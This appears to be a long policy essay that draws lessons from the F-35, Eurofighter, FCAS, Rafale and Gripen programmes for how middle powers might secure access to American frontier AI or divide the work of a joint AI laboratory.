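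The aircraft also took a long time to arrive. In 2003 most partners expected their first F-35s between about 2012 and 2015. The Dutch had their first unit ready for operations at the end of 2021, 20 years after the main development contract. American squadrons got theirs from 2015, more than three years late according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program*. Eurofighter took 17 years from the founding of its joint company to the first squadrons, so by this measure joining the leader saved the Netherlands no time. The stronger argument for joining is that the Netherlands got a stealthy aircraft, in a fleet of more than 1,100 by the end of 2024, for 2.4 per cent of the expected development cost.

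### Buying into American AI

A junior partner in AI would probably negotiate a dependable supply of models and offer something in return, rather than help to train them. Leicht, who sees a sovereign laboratory as a last resort, thinks allies' "best shot" is to secure access deals, become good at using AI, and make American companies depend on them as well. Many allies already depend on American companies. The head of a British cloud company, who would like the government to buy from firms like his, says it spends 90 per cent of its cloud budget with large American providers (Chandler (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*).

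A country can offer a place for data centres. Suppose Norway provides land and cheap electricity to an American AI company, which promises Norwegian users a fixed share of the computing power in return. The company would then have billions of dollars' worth of equipment in Norway and a reason to stay on good terms with the government. After a Dutch court ruling in February 2024, the F-35 warehouse in the Netherlands stopped supplying parts to Israel, which suggests that a host can interrupt what passes through its territory. Norway could likewise switch off the data centre, but that would not enable it to make the company offer Norwegians its newest model.

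Other countries control something AI companies need. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) names the Netherlands, where ASML makes chip-printing machines; Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips; and the Gulf states, which have capital and energy. In principle, each could trade continued supply for guaranteed access to models. The essay also warns that the more the United States depends on a foreign supplier, the harder it will try to replace that supplier at home.

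A country can also trade research for early access to the technology. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models for dangerous abilities, and American developers have let it do so before release because its work is useful to them. This is perhaps the closest thing in AI to having staff in the F-35 programme office.

### What became of the "trusted partners"

Allies looked for firmer guarantees after the United States cut off access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026. Three days after the order, at the G7 summit in France, several delegations discussed exempting "trusted partners" from the restrictions with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. A diplomat said these could be countries or companies, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. A week later, Chandler wrote, Washington had still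 made no commitment.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June without setting up such a scheme. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to restore them. Anthropic went ahead with plans to offer Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The European Union was still asking for Mythos, though it already had a similar OpenAI model. A week earlier, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure critical minerals and other supplies for AI. They had promised to help with supplies without first getting a guarantee of access to the models.

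In July the US administration began deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. The term "trusted partner" had first referred to a possible exemption for allies, but by September it was the name of a White House programme that gave selected companies early access, and outsiders found its rules confusing (The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*).

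Even Britain's testing arrangement proved fragile. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, "because they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had reversed itself and developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the *Telegraph*. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, relaying the *Financial Times*, does not mention access to models. None of these steps gave an allied government an enforceable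 right to use a model.

### Making dependence dependable

An essay in Chicago Policy Review makes the fullest case for what it calls "negotiated dependence". It predicts that the United States will offer allies different versions of the same AI systems. The most trusted allies would get better models sooner, and others would get weaker ones under closer monitoring. The essay proposes that Washington agree on rules before this hierarchy develops by accident. Allies would need to know what determines their level of access, when the United States may restrict it, and what protects them from a sudden cut-off. In return, they would accept common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit their transfer to others. Washington would cut off access only in emergencies and would not use the threat of a cut-off in routine bargaining.

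The F-35 partners had much of this in writing. Their agreements covered what they paid, which data they could use, and their priority over later foreign buyers for deliveries. An AI agreement could be similarly specific, for instance by giving a British hospital 90 days to move to another model if it lost access for any reason other than an emergency.

Leicht doubts any such promise would hold. The current American executive acts quickly, with little regard for long-term consequences, and Leicht believes neither economic interests nor mutual dependence can bind it. This is a serious objection to relying on a treaty alone. But the June order harmed allies by accident, so a duty to notify them first might have prevented some of the damage, even if a determined president could have ignored it.

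Supporters of negotiated dependence recommend limiting reliance on the United States. Chicago Policy Review advises Europe to rebuild its own capacity wherever losing access would be intolerable, starting with electricity, public computing power and secure data infrastructure. This would cost far less than building a frontier laboratory, but an ally would still have to decide which services it could not do without.

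### Orders without control

The usual objection to joining a leader's programme is that a partner gets factory orders but no control. This was largely true for Level III countries in the F-35 programme. Even Britain, which did shape the aircraft, had to worry about access to the technology.

Supporters can reply that these countries could not have bought control with what they paid. Denmark contributed $110 million in cash, which would not have given it much influence over a new European fighter either. A small air force may reasonably prefer a good aircraft that it only partly controls to a larger share in one that might never fly. How much that partial control is worth in a crisis depends mainly on who can change the aircraft's software.

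The objection is more serious for AI, because no ally has yet been offered even a Level III partnership. Most are closer to the position of Israel and Singapore in 2003, which were each to pay about $50 million for limited information about the F-35, with no staff in the programme office. To get more, allies would have to ask for some of what the F-35 partners had, such as having officials present when Washington decides who may use a new model. They would also need time to use their influence. Norway spent several years pressing for more work before it committed to production, whereas the June cut-off began three days after Fable 5's launch and ended 18 days later.

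## The case for one lead, or for not building jointly at all

A joint programme needs either agreement among equal partners or junior partners who accept the leader's decisions. France and Sweden avoided this by each building its own fighter, and their experience supports the view that a complex system needs one company in charge. Hardly any middle power could pay for a frontier AI model alone, so some analysts advise middle powers to leave frontier models to others and spend their money on using AI well.

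### The Rafale and the Gripen

Dassault Aviation has led the Rafale since France left the Eurofighter project. Dassault's main partners are Thales, which supplies electronics, and Safran, which makes the engines. Its chief executive, Éric Trappier, told French deputies that about 500 companies work on the aircraft, all in France (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 58*, 2025). Dassault had only one government to satisfy, though it wanted a single aircraft that could serve both the air force and the navy and carry nuclear weapons.

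Dassault also says it kept costs down. In a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 29* (2012), Charles Edelstenne, Trappier's predecessor, cited the French state auditor's finding that the Rafale programme cost 4.7 per cent more than planned, and a British state audit that put the Eurofighter's overrun at 75 per cent. He gave a cost of €90.3 million for each of 286 Rafales and €147 million for each of 160 Eurofighters. He was comparing his own product with a rival's, and the two unit costs may not cover the same things. France also spread its fixed costs over many more aircraft, but the gap between the overruns is still large.

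The Rafale was slow to enter service even though France built it alone. A demonstrator first flew in July 1986 with American engines, and a French engine replaced one of them in 1990, according to Theatrum Belli's *L'épopée du Rafale*. The aircraft entered service with the French air force in 2006, three years after the first Eurofighters reached their squadrons. *La coopération européenne en matière d'armement* (2018), a report by France's state auditor, the Cour des comptes, found that unaffordable plans were as common in national programmes as in joint ones.

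The Rafale also needed foreign buyers, and for a long time it had none. Edelstenne told the deputies that building fewer than one aircraft a month would endanger the whole supply chain. The first export orders came in 2015, when Egypt and Qatar ordered 24 each, and India ordered 36 the next year. Trappier said exports kept the factories busy when France postponed its own deliveries. The aircraft now sells well. Dassault delivered 26 in 2025, one more than planned, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dassault Aviation*, and in November of that year Ukraine signed a letter of intent for 100 (FMES, 2025). But after leaving Eurofighter, the French government carried the risk for 30 years before it knew the aircraft would sell abroad.

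Sweden's Gripen, which Saab leads, is a smaller aircraft with an engine of American design. The United States can therefore block a sale under its export rules, so a single national lead doesn't guarantee independence. Chatham House calls the Gripen a big export hit and notes that Ukraine has chosen it as the backbone of its fighter force, partly because it can operate from improvised airstrips. Its costs are harder to establish, because comparisons often rest on trade estimates drawn from published budgets rather than on audits. Theatrum Belli's *Le coût des avions de combat* summarises one such estimate.

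One weakness of separate programmes is that they compete for the same customers, as Ukraine's interest in both aircraft illustrates. Chatham House argues that they also spread Europe's money thinly. It says a separate Swedish fighter no longer makes sense, because the Gripen was meant for countries that did not want NATO equipment and Sweden has since joined NATO. Saab could answer that countries are still buying the Gripen.

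### Dassault's argument for a clear leader

Trappier believes whoever has the skills should direct the project. In other industries, he told the deputies, the most capable bidder wins the contract, assembles a team of specialists and answers to the customer for the result. He thinks an alliance should not weaken a competent company to benefit a less competent one. He said governments buy fighters so that their forces can win battles, not to keep factories busy.

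Trappier's model is the nEUROn, an experimental stealth drone that six countries built for €400 million and first flew in December 2012. France paid about half, its procurement agency acted as the lead customer, and Dassault was the prime contractor. Every country received some work, but Dassault did not have to match each share to what the country had paid. Airbus's Spanish unit, for instance, contributed to the wings and the data link (Tran, 2026, *Coalition of the Unwilling*). Trappier says the drone performed better than the French agency had required.

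The nEUROn was a much easier case than a fighter because the partners were building a demonstrator, with no production line to divide, no exports to compete for and no decades of upgrades to plan. France had also paid for its leadership. In FCAS, France was to pay only a third, yet Dassault still wanted to choose the subcontractors. Partners that together provide two thirds of the money may reasonably ask what they get for giving up control.

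The Cour des comptes supports part of Trappier's case. It recommends that joint programmes have one customer and one prime contractor and, like him, finds that strict national shares produce awkward industrial arrangements. The single lead can be a multinational company. In the Cour's example of success, a family of Franco-Italian anti-aircraft missiles, the two governments had agreed on what they needed, and MBDA, which already combined several countries' missile businesses, divided the work itself.

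A country can also begin alone and let others join once the project exists. When a six-country plan for observation satellites fell behind, France started its own programme of two satellites in 2010. Germany became interested two years later and agreed in 2015 to pay for much of a third. France avoided the long negotiation that usually comes before a joint project, but it had to be able to afford the first two satellites by itself.

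It is less clear whether France could afford to build a fighter alone. Trappier said in March 2026 that a purely French one would cost less than €50 billion. An analyst told Tran that this would come to about €3 billion a year over 15 years, and more at the peak. The €50 billion figure is a manufacturer's estimate for an aircraft that doesn't exist yet, and in 2018 the Cour des comptes thought it almost impossible for France to replace the Rafale, its main tank and its aircraft carrier alone. It also pointed out that a country needs a strong national industry before it can go alone. In AI, the nearest equivalents to Dassault among the middle powers are companies like Mistral and Cohere, and neither has yet built a frontier model.

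### Spending on use instead of frontier models

Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Three guest contributors make a similar case in RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*. They accept that some military uses may need the fastest models, but they think a model near the frontier is good enough for most work, in fields from manufacturing to shipping, if people build it into their daily routines. A shipyard that connects a slightly weaker model to its design and scheduling software may well gain more than one whose staff occasionally consult the best model in a browser.

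They propose a partnership between Britain and Canada, which other allies could join later. The two countries would jointly fund defence AI projects that are nearly ready for use, buy some systems together, share standards and tests, and exchange specialists. This cooperation would be much easier to undo than a joint fighter programme. If the two governments disagreed about one purchase, each could buy separately and continue cooperating on the rest. But the proposal assumes that someone will keep selling them a near-frontier AI model.

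Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives more weight to concerns about supply. It recommends pooling only what needs scale, such as large training runs, computers, energy and testing, while countries and companies keep control of the applications they build on top. It identifies AI for factories, machines and infrastructure as the best opening. Middle powers would struggle to compete on price in this market, since China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. They should therefore concentrate on customers such as hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, which may refuse a Chinese controller however cheap it is.

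Brookings would start with Noetra, a Japanese venture developing models for robots with investment from 44 companies and organisations. Competing manufacturers could train a shared model without their data leaving the factory. The training software would run on the local data at each plant and send back only the resulting adjustments to the model. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still depend on American exports.

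Brookings wants governments to create a market by committing part of their purchasing in advance and opening their tenders to one another's suppliers. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services, compared with up to €10 billion in public money for the EU's planned AI data centres. A company with a guaranteed hospital contract could borrow against it, much as Airbus could with its first airline orders. Reciprocal tenders would also reduce the problem of several national suppliers each competing for a small home market.

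This plan is less ambitious than a frontier laboratory but may cost as much. Brookings expects it to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, the same order of magnitude as Leicht's estimate for a frontier project, and says the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. The plan would also pool major training runs, so members would still have to build some expensive things together. For these, Brookings reaches a conclusion close to Trappier's. It contrasts Airbus, a company responsible for delivering an aircraft, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project in which no single party was responsible for any product. Gaia-X spent years on standards and pilot projects without producing a competitor to the American providers.

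Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) suggests that countries wanting to specialise should concentrate on one or two areas. They would also have to hold on to the companies that make them strong in those areas. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss for Britain. It recommends that governments have the power to block such sales.

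Specialising could still fail if the best general models let foreign companies overtake the specialists. *Against Comparative Advantage* (2026) makes this objection and compares the position of middle powers without access to frontier models with Japan's position when American steam-powered warships arrived. It predicts that frontier access will determine which companies win in only some markets, mainly those in which a small lead grows quickly. A railway signalling company with decades of private operating data and a safety licence looks fairly secure, but a company that sells general office software doesn't.

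### Staying a few months behind

A country could also back a national "fast follower", a developer that stays some months behind the frontier at lower cost. Chinese companies have done this with some success and Mistral with less. South Korea pays several groups of companies to compete. According to its science ministry, the research group Epoch AI counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones.

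Leicht considers a follower insufficient if the United States withholds its best models and unnecessary if it keeps selling them. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Leicht added that a follower might not be able to keep up cheaply. A follower that does all its own research and finishes four months late spends almost as much as the leader but never has the best product to sell. A follower can save money by studying the leading models, and perhaps by training its own on their outputs (distillation), but only while those models are available. If the United States withheld them, this follower would lose its source just when its government most needed it. The leaders would meanwhile have better AI agents to help with their research, so the gap would probably grow.

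Washington might also object to a follower that is published openly. The interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested presenting such a model as a democratic alternative to Chinese ones. Leicht replied that the United States would then have only four months to prepare its defences before every terrorist group had the same capabilities, and American companies would have only as long to earn money from a model before a free one undercut it. These objections apply less to a follower that a government keeps for its own use.

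Leicht, however, also allows for cases between a complete cut-off and open sale. Leicht distinguishes access for ordinary businesses from access for selected, security-checked companies and for governments, and treats business access as the easiest to obtain. An American company that had promised such access in return for a data centre would also have a reason to lobby Washington to preserve it. A country could therefore have excellent commercial access while its defence ministry had none. A follower model running on the ministry's own computers could search classified files or check the ministry's software, even if it could not match an adversary's best system. Chatham House likewise recommends real independence for defence, essential infrastructure and sensitive government services, and accepts dependence elsewhere.

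A follower can also help a country negotiate. Suppose a frontier model is worth €10 billion a year to a country that has no useful alternative. The supplier can charge almost €10 billion, or demand concessions of that value, before the country would do better to refuse. If the country has a follower worth €7 billion a year, the limit falls to €3 billion, even if the country hardly ever uses it. But if the frontier moves so far ahead that the follower is worth only €1 billion, the limit rises to €9 billion. Free Chinese models may already provide some of the same protection. As Brookings observes, they weaken the commercial case for building another general model, so a national follower adds most where a government would not trust a Chinese one.

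Leicht accepts that followers have such uses and adds that companies could train them further on data they want to keep private. The remaining disagreement is about how much to spend, and a follower looks worthwhile at a few billion euros.

Middle powers could gain some of the bargaining power of a joint AI model without building one. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes that they first combine what they already control, including Dutch chip-making machines, Korean memory chips and Canadian energy, and negotiate together for access. The Dutch machines alone gave Europe almost no leverage, because the United States could retaliate over security, finance or trade. Washington could try to divide this coalition, as it could a joint laboratory, but the members would learn whether they could stay together before spending $500 billion. Brookings advises against presenting such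 supplies as a means of pressure, since that could provoke the confrontation the middle powers want to avoid.

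## Who gets which work, and who decides

The partners in both the Eurofighter and FCAS programmes found it easier to divide the manufacturing work than the decision-making. The Eurofighter partners gave each country a fixed share of the work, and they produced a good aircraft many years late. The FCAS partners agreed on equal shares but could never agree on what it meant for one company to lead.

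### Eurofighter's shares

Britain, Germany and Italy agreed in August 1985 to go ahead without France. Britain and Germany each took 38 per cent of the work and Italy 24 per cent, according to *Eurofighter Typhoon Part 1* (Ritchie, 2025), a study from the Royal Air Force's historical branch. Spain joined a few weeks later, and the partners had to recalculate the shares. Britain and Germany planned to buy 250 aircraft each, Italy 165 and Spain 100. These early figures are less certain than the rest because they come from a copy of a Wikipedia article on The Great Canadian Model Builders Web Page (2013). Britain received 33 per cent of the development work, which matched its share of the 765 planned aircraft.

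| Country | First planned order | Share of development | Order in the 1998 contract | Share of production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | 250 | 33% | 232 | 37% |
| Germany | 250 | 33% | 180 | 29% |
| Italy | 165 | 21% | 121 | 20% |
| Spain | 100 | 13% | 87 | 14% |

Germany nearly dropped out between the two sets of orders. In 1992 it decided not to go ahead with production, and a British minister promised to examine all the alternatives (Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, 1992). Germany stayed but planned to buy only 140 aircraft. The other three countries were buying 440 in total, so German industry would have been entitled to about 24 per cent of the production work.

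In January 1996 Germany raised its order by 40 aircraft to 180, which brought its share up to 29 per cent. The British minister James Arbuthnot told MPs that this had "largely resolved the question of workshare" (Hansard, 1996). An MP from Lancashire, where British Aerospace built its fighters, thanked Arbuthnot for holding firm and asked whether his own constituents would get billions of pounds of extra work. Under this rule, a government can get more work for its industry by ordering more fighters than it had planned, whether or not its air force wants them.

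The work shares also stayed in place after the orders they were based on had changed. Britain later cut its purchase to 160 aircraft, about 34 per cent of the 472 that the four countries had then ordered, according to the National Audit Office's *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011). Yet British companies still had 37 per cent of component production in 2024, according to PwC Strategy&'s *Eurofighter industrial and economic assessment* (2024). The study estimates that 83 new aircraft for Germany and Spain, with related upgrades and support, would sustain about 21,500 jobs a year. About 7,800 of those jobs would be in Britain, which had ordered none of the new aircraft. To correct this, the partners would have had to move production lines that companies had already paid for. Marrone reports that the GCAP partners want looser rules, partly because basing shares on first orders caused trouble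 for Eurofighter.

### One wing, four assembly lines

The Eurofighter partners divided even the wings between countries. Alenia of Italy (now part of Leonardo) builds the left wing and CASA of Spain (now part of Airbus) builds the right, though the two are nearly mirror images. Alenia also makes the outer flaperons, the moving surfaces on the back edge of each wing, while British Aerospace makes the inner ones. The wings join a centre fuselage built in Germany, using attachment frames made in Britain. Doyle, who described the arrangements for Flight International as production began, lists a similar split for the rear fuselage, with British Aerospace building the first stage and Alenia the other two.

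Each country then assembles its own aircraft, at Warton in England, Manching in Germany, Turin in Italy and Getafe in Spain (Airbus, 2024). Doyle called this politically expedient but not the most efficient way to build 620 fighters. Programme officials answered that final assembly is a small part of the manufacturing cost, and that hardly any component is made in more than one place. Every government could therefore show its voters a factory that turned out complete fighters, while only the German factory needed the machinery for centre fuselages. The companies also shared a digital model of the aircraft, so their engineers could find parts that didn't fit before anyone made them.

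Spain was entitled to 13 per cent of the development work but lacked the companies to do it, especially in electronics and engine accessories. A British ambassador warned that the factory meant for Spain's engine work was "no more than a green field". Spain offered to take less of this work at first and make up the difference later with simulators and ground equipment. Its partners refused because they would have had to pay more in the meantime. Spain finally signed the development agreement in November 1988, about five months after the others, with a promise of help from Rolls-Royce.

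The help led to a new Spanish engine company, ITP, which later worked on the FCAS engine. For a government that joins a programme to build up its industry, as Spain did, that result is worth some delay. But Britain and the other partners bore part of the cost and got little in return except Spain's continued membership.

### How four governments chose a radar

A technical decision on the Eurofighter could pass through six levels. The joint company made a recommendation, the governments' agency in Munich evaluated it, and a board of officials from the four countries then considered it. If the board's members disagreed, the question went to a steering committee of more senior officials, then to the heads of procurement in each defence ministry, and finally to the ministers. The choice of radar went as far as the ministers, and Ritchie follows it at each stage.

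Britain wanted a new European radar designed by Ferranti, whose defence business was in Edinburgh. Germany preferred one from the German company AEG, based on an American radar that Germany had already chosen for its older Phantom fighters. Officials knew of this disagreement by March 1986. The companies held a competition, then invited a second round of bids because the governments could not agree on what the radar had to do. In January 1989 the joint company reported that it had no recommendation. Its British member favoured Ferranti and its German member AEG.

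British and German officials then commissioned an independent technical review, which found that the two radars carried similar risks but only Ferranti's met the British requirement. Germany still objected. MBB, the German partner, had to fit the radar into the aircraft and would lose money if the radar came late, so Germany demanded a guarantee against that loss. Many Germans also felt that Britain already led on the airframe and the engine. Ferranti could not reassure the Germans, because in September 1989 it revealed losses of £215 million from a fraud at an American company it had bought.

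The deadlock broke in January 1990, when GEC, a larger British company, bought Ferranti's radar business. GEC and its partners agreed to cover German losses from a late radar, up to a limit first put at 200 million marks. The governments signed the arrangement in May, more than four years after the dispute began. The technical studies had settled little because the German objection was by then mainly about money. If the partners had decided in 1986 who would pay for a late radar, they might have saved several years.

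The radar was an extreme case, but the partners also took about two years to choose a temporary engine for the first two prototypes, even though production aircraft would use a different one.

Decisions remained slow after the Typhoon entered service. The current agency, NETMA, manages the contracts, but the four governments still have to agree on every upgrade. They are supposed to respond within 40 working days but often struggle to. Their needs have also diverged. In 2008–09 Britain flew its Typhoons for 10,000 hours, while none of the other three countries reached 4,000. Britain also wanted the ability to attack ground targets sooner than the others did.

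Britain alone paid for a first ground-attack upgrade. The air force had it ready for combat in July 2008, four years after the ministry first asked industry for it. A second upgrade, for newer aircraft, needed all four governments to agree on the use of test aircraft and equipment. The request went out in April 2005, and in 2011 the National Audit Office expected the first deliveries in June 2012. The second upgrade was a much bigger job, at £445 million against £119 million, so the need for agreement explains only part of the extra three years.

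The National Audit Office makes a similar distinction for the whole aircraft, which entered British service 54 months late. It attributes 22 months to the collaborative arrangements and the other 32 to difficult technology, which the rigid workshare made harder to manage. The partners have since simplified some procedures. For example, they used to need a four-nation agreement to certify that the aircraft was airworthy, but now they share one process and can delegate approvals to one another or to industry (ADS's *Eurofighter and NETMA streamline Type and Airworthiness Certification process*).

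### FCAS, from 2017 to June 2026

Dassault's quarrel with its FCAS partners had a precedent in the Eurofighter talks. Between 1983 and 1985, France asked for a smaller aircraft that could attack ground targets and perhaps fly from a carrier, and wanted the programme run from Paris. Dassault was already building its own demonstrator. Ritchie thinks the other countries were probably better off without France, because a later French departure might have ended the partnership.

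Dassault and Airbus agreed to work together on the FCAS fighter at the Berlin air show in 2018 (Aviation Week, *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce*, 2026). The governments divided the programme into seven work packages, called pillars. *The Restructuring of FCAS* (Archambault, 2026), a study for the German research institute DGAP, lists the companies responsible for each.

| Pillar | France | Germany | Spain |
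| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fighter | Dassault (lead) | Airbus | Airbus |
| Engine | Safran (leads design) | MTU Aero (leads servicing) | ITP Aero |
| Drones | MBDA | Airbus (lead) | Satnus |
| Combat cloud | Thales | Airbus (lead) | Indra |
| Sensors | Thales | FCMS, a group of companies | Indra (lead) |
| Stealth | Dassault | Airbus | Airbus |
| Simulation | Dassault | Airbus | Indra |

A common plan was meant to ensure that the seven pillars would work together. They all had to move at the same time from studies to technology development and then to demonstrators. If the engine makers were ready to build a test engine but the fighter's designers had not agreed on a shape, the engine had to wait.

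Spain's arrival in 2019 upset arrangements that the French and German companies had just made. Each country was now to have a third of the work. Airbus represented both Germany and Spain, so Dassault led the fighter while doing a third of the work on it. Trappier complained that Dassault was in the minority. Archambault calls this a "fig leaf", because the three contractors had to agree unanimously and Airbus could not outvote Dassault. But that rule gave Dassault only a veto, and Trappier wanted the power to decide.

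In 2022 the French and German governments had to force a compromise to move the programme from its first studies into technology development, a phase worth €3.2 billion. The next contract would have paid for a flying demonstrator of the fighter by 2029 or 2030. Tran reports that the companies never signed it because they were still quarrelling over control of the project. In spring 2025 there were reports that Dassault wanted 80 per cent of the work on the fighter. CEPA, a Washington research institute, repeats the figure, but Dassault denies having asked for it.

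The companies also disagreed about who would own the technology and who could see it. Dassault already knew how to design a complete fighter. Airbus wanted to learn the "know why" as well as the "know how", as Tran puts it. A drawing shows a factory what shape to make an air intake, but the test results and rejected designs behind it explain why that shape works. An engineer who has those results and designs can design the next intake without Dassault. Dassault feared that Airbus and Germany had joined mainly to get this knowledge and would later build their own fighter, writes Fiott (2026) for CSDS, a Brussels research centre. Germany feared that it would pay for development without getting any control. It also worried that it would need Dassault to repair and maintain the finished aircraft, according to ICDS's *The FCAS Collapse and Europe's Enduring Coordination Problem* (2026).

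Trappier told French parliamentarians that by September 2025 the partners still had not agreed on the size of the aircraft. Size mattered because France required a nuclear-capable carrier aircraft, which has to be light enough for the ship's catapults and strong enough for hard landings. These limits shape the whole design. In February 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said publicly that his country's forces did not need such an aircraft. That month the German aerospace industry association and the trade union IG Metall called for two separate fighters, while President Macron insisted on one.

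Trappier said on 4 March that the project was dead if Airbus would not work with Dassault. In early June, Merz and Macron talked at a summit in Montenegro and concluded they could not end the deadlock. German officials announced on 8 June that the two countries were giving up the joint fighter (Rinke).

### Why the fighter failed

Merz's explanation, that France and Germany needed different aircraft, is true but does not account for the timing. France had wanted a nuclear-capable carrier aircraft since 2017, and the three countries had earlier agreed on common requirements. Merz raised the objection after months of argument over technology and management, and Fiott calls this an "interesting about-face". French experts told Archambault that the nuclear equipment belonged to a separate French part of the programme and need not have affected the shared work. The air forces' needs did differ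 in other ways, since Germany and Spain wanted a stealthier aircraft with an emphasis on air combat, which Germany meant to fly alongside the F-35, while France needed one type to replace both its Rafales and its older attack aircraft. Still, partners that trusted each other might have settled these differences in the first years.

Company rivalry explains more. The engine makers worked for the same governments under the same plan, and they got on much better. Safran and MTU Aero formed a company they owned equally. MTU took the front of the engine and Safran the rear, and they agreed in advance who would handle design and maintenance. Both had long experience of such ventures, and both had something to learn, because the engine was to be far more powerful than those in the Rafale and the Eurofighter. The companies working on sensors and the combat cloud also gave each contractor control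 of its own package.

But the engine makers had an easier task. Two teams can design the front and rear of an engine separately once they have agreed on how the parts meet, while a change to a fighter's wing affects its weight, range and stealth. Some of the people Archambault interviewed also thought that giving each company its own territory might hold back the technology. Even the engine partnership had trouble with Spain. Spain's ITP became a "main partner" and was given some of the parts to make, but it had no stake in the company and no role in running it.

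Archambault puts most of the blame on the governments. Only they could say what the fighter was for, and nine years after the start they still hadn't. The 2022 compromise pushed the companies into the next phase before they had resolved their differences. Fiott gives more equal weight to company rivalry, political differences and weak governance. He adds that nobody below the president and chancellor had the authority to settle a dispute, so any quarrel over subcontractors could become one between France and Germany.

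But firmer direction would have needed a government willing to overrule its own company. Arun Dawson of King's College London notes in Asia Times that the Dassault family controls Dassault, while Airbus is partly state-owned. He thinks the French government saw French leadership of the design as a matter of national independence, so it had little wish to overrule Dassault. Trappier said openly that political instructions to cooperate did not give the company a reason to share its export sales.

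Dassault had less to lose than its partners. It believed it could build a fighter without Airbus, so it could hold out for leadership, and Germany saw no reason to pay a third of the cost on those terms. The governments are to blame mainly for finding this out so late. They could have refused to pay for more than the first studies until the companies had agreed in writing on who would lead and who would own the technology. That condition might have ended the joint fighter in 2019, but Germany would have had seven more years to look for another fighter.

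It is uncertain how much of FCAS will survive. Rinke reported that the remaining systems would probably keep the name, partly so that Macron would not have to declare the whole project dead. ICDS expects work on the combat cloud and the sensors to continue. Archambault calls it "illusory" to talk of simply continuing, because the existing contracts have expired or soon will, and any new ones would need new aims and perhaps new teams. The combat cloud has the best chance of surviving because it could also connect aircraft that are already flying, whereas an engine designed for the cancelled fighter would need another aircraft.

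### What an AI laboratory could divide

Archambault concludes that partners should delegate work where the components are easy to separate and each company can develop its own. The same test is useful for a joint AI laboratory, whose members would probably argue over data centres, jobs, languages, military uses and research leadership. Some of these are much easier to divide than others.

The computers that run a finished model are the closest equivalent to Eurofighter's assembly lines, because every member could host some. Each data centre would hold a copy of the weights and process queries from its own country. Spreading the computers out wastes little, since the partners need enough of them to serve all their users anyway. Governments would get a visible national facility, and ministries could keep their data in the country.

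Training is harder to spread across countries because the computers have to keep exchanging results. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, a full set of adjustments is two terabytes, which a 400-gigabit-per-second link between France and Japan would take 40 seconds to send. If each step of training takes ten seconds, the computers will spend most of their time waiting. Engineers can cut the waiting to less than 1 per cent of the time by letting each site work alone for, say, 500 steps between exchanges, but the sites' copies of the model then diverge, and the result may be a slightly worse model. A partnership could accept that loss to train at two or three sites, but spreading the work across ten to please its members would make its most expensive product less efficient.

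Other stages are easier to split between countries. In later training, computers in different countries can generate and check the model's attempts at problems with much less communication, and small experiments can run anywhere. So a country that doesn't get the main cluster could still have a large data centre that does useful work, although its government would have to resist complaints that the country had only come second.

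Data centres employ few people once they are built, so a member that wants skilled jobs should ask for research teams instead. It could host the teams that test models for dangerous abilities, prepare scientific data or adapt the model for hospitals. These teams need to agree on formats and deadlines with the rest of the laboratory, but they can organise their own work. AI agents now do much of a laboratory's programming, so there may be fewer jobs to share out than governments expect.

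A strict quota would cause the problem Spain had with its 13 per cent. A country that pays a tenth of the budget might have no team able to do a tenth of the most difficult research. It would be better to let such a country start with testing or data and send some of its researchers to the core team to learn. The partners would have to agree on this at the beginning, because by the time Spain offered to take a different kind of work, the others had already settled their budgets.

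The partners can divide work by language after the main training. A Korean team, for example, can take a copy of the model, train it further on Korean text and have Korean speakers grade its answers, without affecting anyone else. But the partners must agree on the mix of languages in the original training data. Suppose the model will be trained on 20 trillion words and a government demands that a tenth of them be in its language. If only 200 billion words of good text exist in that language, the laboratory will have to use each document ten times or add poor material. Either would use up computing time that could have improved the model's reasoning in every language, including that one. A government would do better to ask for a certain standard of performance in its language and let the researchers decide how to reach it.

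Military uses might divide the members as sharply as the carrier requirement did in FCAS. AI would be easier to adapt, because France could train its own copy of the model on classified material without changing Germany's, whereas a carrier aircraft's heavier undercarriage adds weight for everyone who flies the shared design. But the copies would still share their main training data. If one member insisted on removing all material about cyberattacks from it, the others would also start with a model less able to help defend against them. The partners would need to agree on a rule for such material before training began.

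The main training run cannot be divided in this way. Each adjustment changes weights that the model uses for many tasks, so one country cannot build a separate part of the model as it could build a jet's left wing. Somebody has to choose a single design, size and mixture of data, and be able to change the plan quickly. If the model's predictions suddenly get worse halfway through, the team may need to decide within hours whether to carry on or go back to a saved copy and try different settings.

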